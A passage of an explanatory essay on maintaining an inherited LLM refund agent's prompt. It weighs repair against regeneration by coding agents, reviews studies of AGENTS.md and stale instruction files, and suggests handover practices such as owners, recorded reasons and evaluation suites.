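The case for repair is that old systems contain requirements nobody remembers. The Friday line, for example, now stops refunds on payments that have not cleared. Its author never intended this, and a new team working from the written refund policy would have no reason to include it, so the shop would discover the omission by losing money. Agents also did slightly worse with Chakrabarti's shortened instruction files, which weakly supports repair.

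However, old systems preserve mistakes as well as requirements. The Friday line also makes the agent refuse honest customers, and it will keep doing so if the team keeps every line for fear of losing something. Repair works best when a mistake would be serious and the maintainer has some way to find out what each part does. There is much less reason to repair an agent that drafts internal summaries, where a forgotten requirement would lead to a complaint and a quick edit.

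### Regenerating with coding agents

The newest position is that capable coding agents have made this choice less important, because if good tests exist, an agent can rewrite the system at any time without anyone having to understand the old version.

The evidence about what agents can do is strong. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's November results for public models and adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed the length doubling every four months. The update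 added much longer tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, although models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. The refund agent is a small system, so models could probably rewrite its code and prompt easily.

Companies have begun to use AI models to migrate old code. Moon reports in *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs* (2026) that OpenAI announced better COBOL abilities in October. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, says the newest models mostly pass the company's tests, but that translation is only half the challenge. The new program must also preserve the business logic, the precision of the arithmetic and the system's behaviour in use. For example, if it rounds interest differently, every account could be wrong by a penny even though the translation looks correct.

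Cisco has gone further, giving an engineer an unlimited AI budget to replace nearly all its legacy code within two years, according to PYMNTS. The plan shows Cisco's confidence in the method but doesn't yet show that it works. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* says that agents can finish such projects in months but that change management still limits how fast they go. Because Anthropic sells the agents, its admission about change management is more informative than its estimate of months.

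Prompts can be regenerated in the same way. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) presents RuleEvolve, a method that generates rules for coding agents, scores them on tasks and prunes them. With GPT-5 mini on one benchmark, agents using its rules passed 46% of the tasks, compared with 31% using human-written rules, and used nearly 40% fewer tokens. On an easier benchmark, its rules mostly made the code shorter. This is good evidence that a program can write better instructions than a person when it has a reliable score to aim at, which in this case came from the benchmark.

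### Who supplies the tests

Tests matter so much here because they make an unreliable agent useful by showing which of its attempts worked. If each attempt at a rewrite succeeds half the time, and attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Real attempts are not fully independent, since an agent may fail the same way each time. More importantly, a company without good tests will have five versions and no way to pick the right one. A review of METR's earlier work, published on the programming blog emptysqua.re, likewise says the most important question for month-long tasks is whether you have a test oracle, meaning some way to tell right results from wrong ones.

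There are three possible sources of tests for an inherited agent.

Developers can easily use the old agent to generate thousands of characterisation tests, which record what a system currently does. But a replacement that a coding agent wrote to pass those tests would also ban Friday refunds.

A language model can write tests from the prompt and the refund policy. This helps produce unusual cases, but models still seem weaker at deciding what is worth testing. In METR's November study, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge, and Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. Designing research evaluations is much harder than writing refund cases, so a model's refund tests may still be useful. But if nobody has written down what the shop wants, the model won't have that information.

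Every option that changes the agent's behaviour requires the missing decisions, which are the scarce input. People in the shop can supply them, and a model can do most of the work of turning them into tests. Regeneration removes most of the editing effort, which was already the smallest part of the estimate.

Work can also pass tests without being good enough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) cites studies in which agents struggled to rebuild whole software libraries from written requirements. Models are improving quickly, so those results may already be out of date, but better models will not fix incomplete requirements.

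For the refund agent, a combination makes the most sense. The maintainer should put the three payment checks into code now, while the old model is still available for comparison. Someone with authority over refunds can then settle the disputed cases, and a model can redraft the prompt, using the resulting tests to check it. The maintainer should keep the old prompt and the records of its behaviour, because they may contain another requirement like the one about uncleared payments.

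### Whether instruction files help at all

A maintainer might reasonably ask whether an agent's instructions help before spending hours preserving them. The evidence is mixed, and nearly all of it is about coding agents.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written an instruction file. With these files, the agents' success rate improved by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be chance. Model-written files lowered it by 2%, which could be chance too. Both kinds made the agents take more steps, and the model-written files raised costs by 23%.

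*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found nearly the opposite effect on efficiency. With an instruction file, the average run fell from 163 seconds to 130, and agents produced 20% fewer output tokens. The studies used different tasks and agents and measured efficiency differently, so both could be right. A shorter run is an improvement only if the agent does the job as well as before.

Instruction files had no measurable effect on success in Khatri's experiment. When he examined the near misses, he found that agents had usually made a mistake in building the feature, such as choosing the wrong approach, that no fact in the file would have prevented. One file may have saved time by warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner. That comparison is only suggestive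 because it covers just five tasks.

Specific instructions seem to have more effect than general descriptions. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, overviews of a project didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. But agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when AGENTS.md mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

These results probably understate the value of a business agent's prompt. A coding agent can work out most of what an instruction file would contain by reading the project's code. The refund agent can't learn from a customer's email that promotional orders are final sale, so deleting that instruction removes its only source for the rule.

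The evidence that an instruction's accuracy matters is clearer than the evidence that its presence does. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examined three outdated instructions from real projects: a test command, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. Two models fixed 22 bugs with each instruction left outdated, corrected or removed, in a total of 732 runs.

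The agents fixed nearly every bug in every version, so measuring only whether they succeeded would have shown no harm. But they used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs. It pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests, and because of how the agents shortened the output, the computer reported success. In 19 of its 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its own repair tested nothing. The model usually recovered, but it made about two extra tool calls per run. The agents never used the outdated code location, because the tasks didn't require it.

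Correcting the instructions removed all this wasted work, while deleting them removed most of it. With no test command, Sonnet still needed as many tool calls as it did with the outdated one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Mehtiyev and colleagues also describe an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues on coding standards, in which agents made the preferred choice 100% of the time with an accurate written standard, 33% with none and 0% with a bad one. So deleting a doubtful line is usually better than leaving a wrong one, but finding the correct instruction is better than either.

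### Preparing for the next departure

The present maintainer will leave too. Several practices could make the next handover easier, but researchers have tested few of them on agents.

| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A named owner | Advised, not tested on agents |
| Reasons beside instructions | Tested with a language model as the maintainer, not with people |
| Dates beside instructions | Advised |
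| Expiry dates on workarounds | Advised |
| Shared review | Simulated on ordinary software |
| An evaluation suite kept with the prompt | Supported by experience of migrations, without a comparison group |
| Asking the agent to report conflicts | Tested on two coding agents |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving each instruction a reason for existing and an owner, with ownership specific enough to prompt a review when something relevant changes, such as the build system. Having someone edit the file is not enough. The three outdated instructions that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied had survived 2, 4 and 13 later edits to their files. For the refund agent, the finance department should know whom to tell when payment terms change.

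Recorded reasons have the most direct support. In Chakrabarti's experiment, they almost eliminated the surplus instructions, but the maintainer was a language model with perfect access to its own notes. People may write only "fixes refund bug". A maintainer also has to choose where to put the reasons. Including them in the prompt may help the model apply a rule sensibly, but the added text could also change its behaviour, so the tests should run again. Reasons kept in a separate file can't affect the model, but the next person may not find them.

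**Expiry dates** suit workarounds better than business rules, though nobody seems to have tested them on prompts. A workaround corrects a fault in a particular model version, so a note such as "Retest without this line on every new model" would be more useful than a calendar date. The expiry should trigger a test rather than automatic deletion, because a workaround can acquire another purpose, as the Friday line did.

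**Shared review** spreads knowledge in simulations on ordinary software, and for a prompt it takes only a few minutes. The best reviewer for the refund agent may be someone in finance who knows nothing about language models but would notice a ban on every Friday order. Such problems are easier to notice in small changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that large generated rewrites make outdated claims and contradictions harder to spot, which is a drawback of regenerating a prompt often.

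Evidence from teams with and without an **evaluation suite** supports having one. Tafreshipour and colleagues could rerun very few of the prompts they tried, while Tursio used its test suite to find and repair the faults in its migration. Teams should store the suite with the prompt, along with the date and author of each decision. OpenAI's decision to shut down its Evals tool is a good reason not to leave the only copy with a provider.

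Agents can help keep their own instructions current, but only if asked. None of the agents that Mehtiyev and colleagues tested repaired the outdated file, even when they noticed other parts were wrong. In the sentence they added to users' instruction files, Xu and Wu also told agents to point out each inconsistency they found, and both agents did so in all 160 runs. The refund agent could report any case where its instructions conflict with the order record, giving its owner a list of lines to check.

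Suppose the shop decides that it still has final sales and that the ban on refunds for other Friday orders was a mistake. The Friday line could then become "Do not refund final-sale orders." The note beside it would record that the head of customer care decided this in December 2026 and that the line replaces a ban on all Friday refunds, and would include a link to the test cases. It should also record that the code now checks deadlines and cleared payments, so that the next maintainer doesn't restore the ban.
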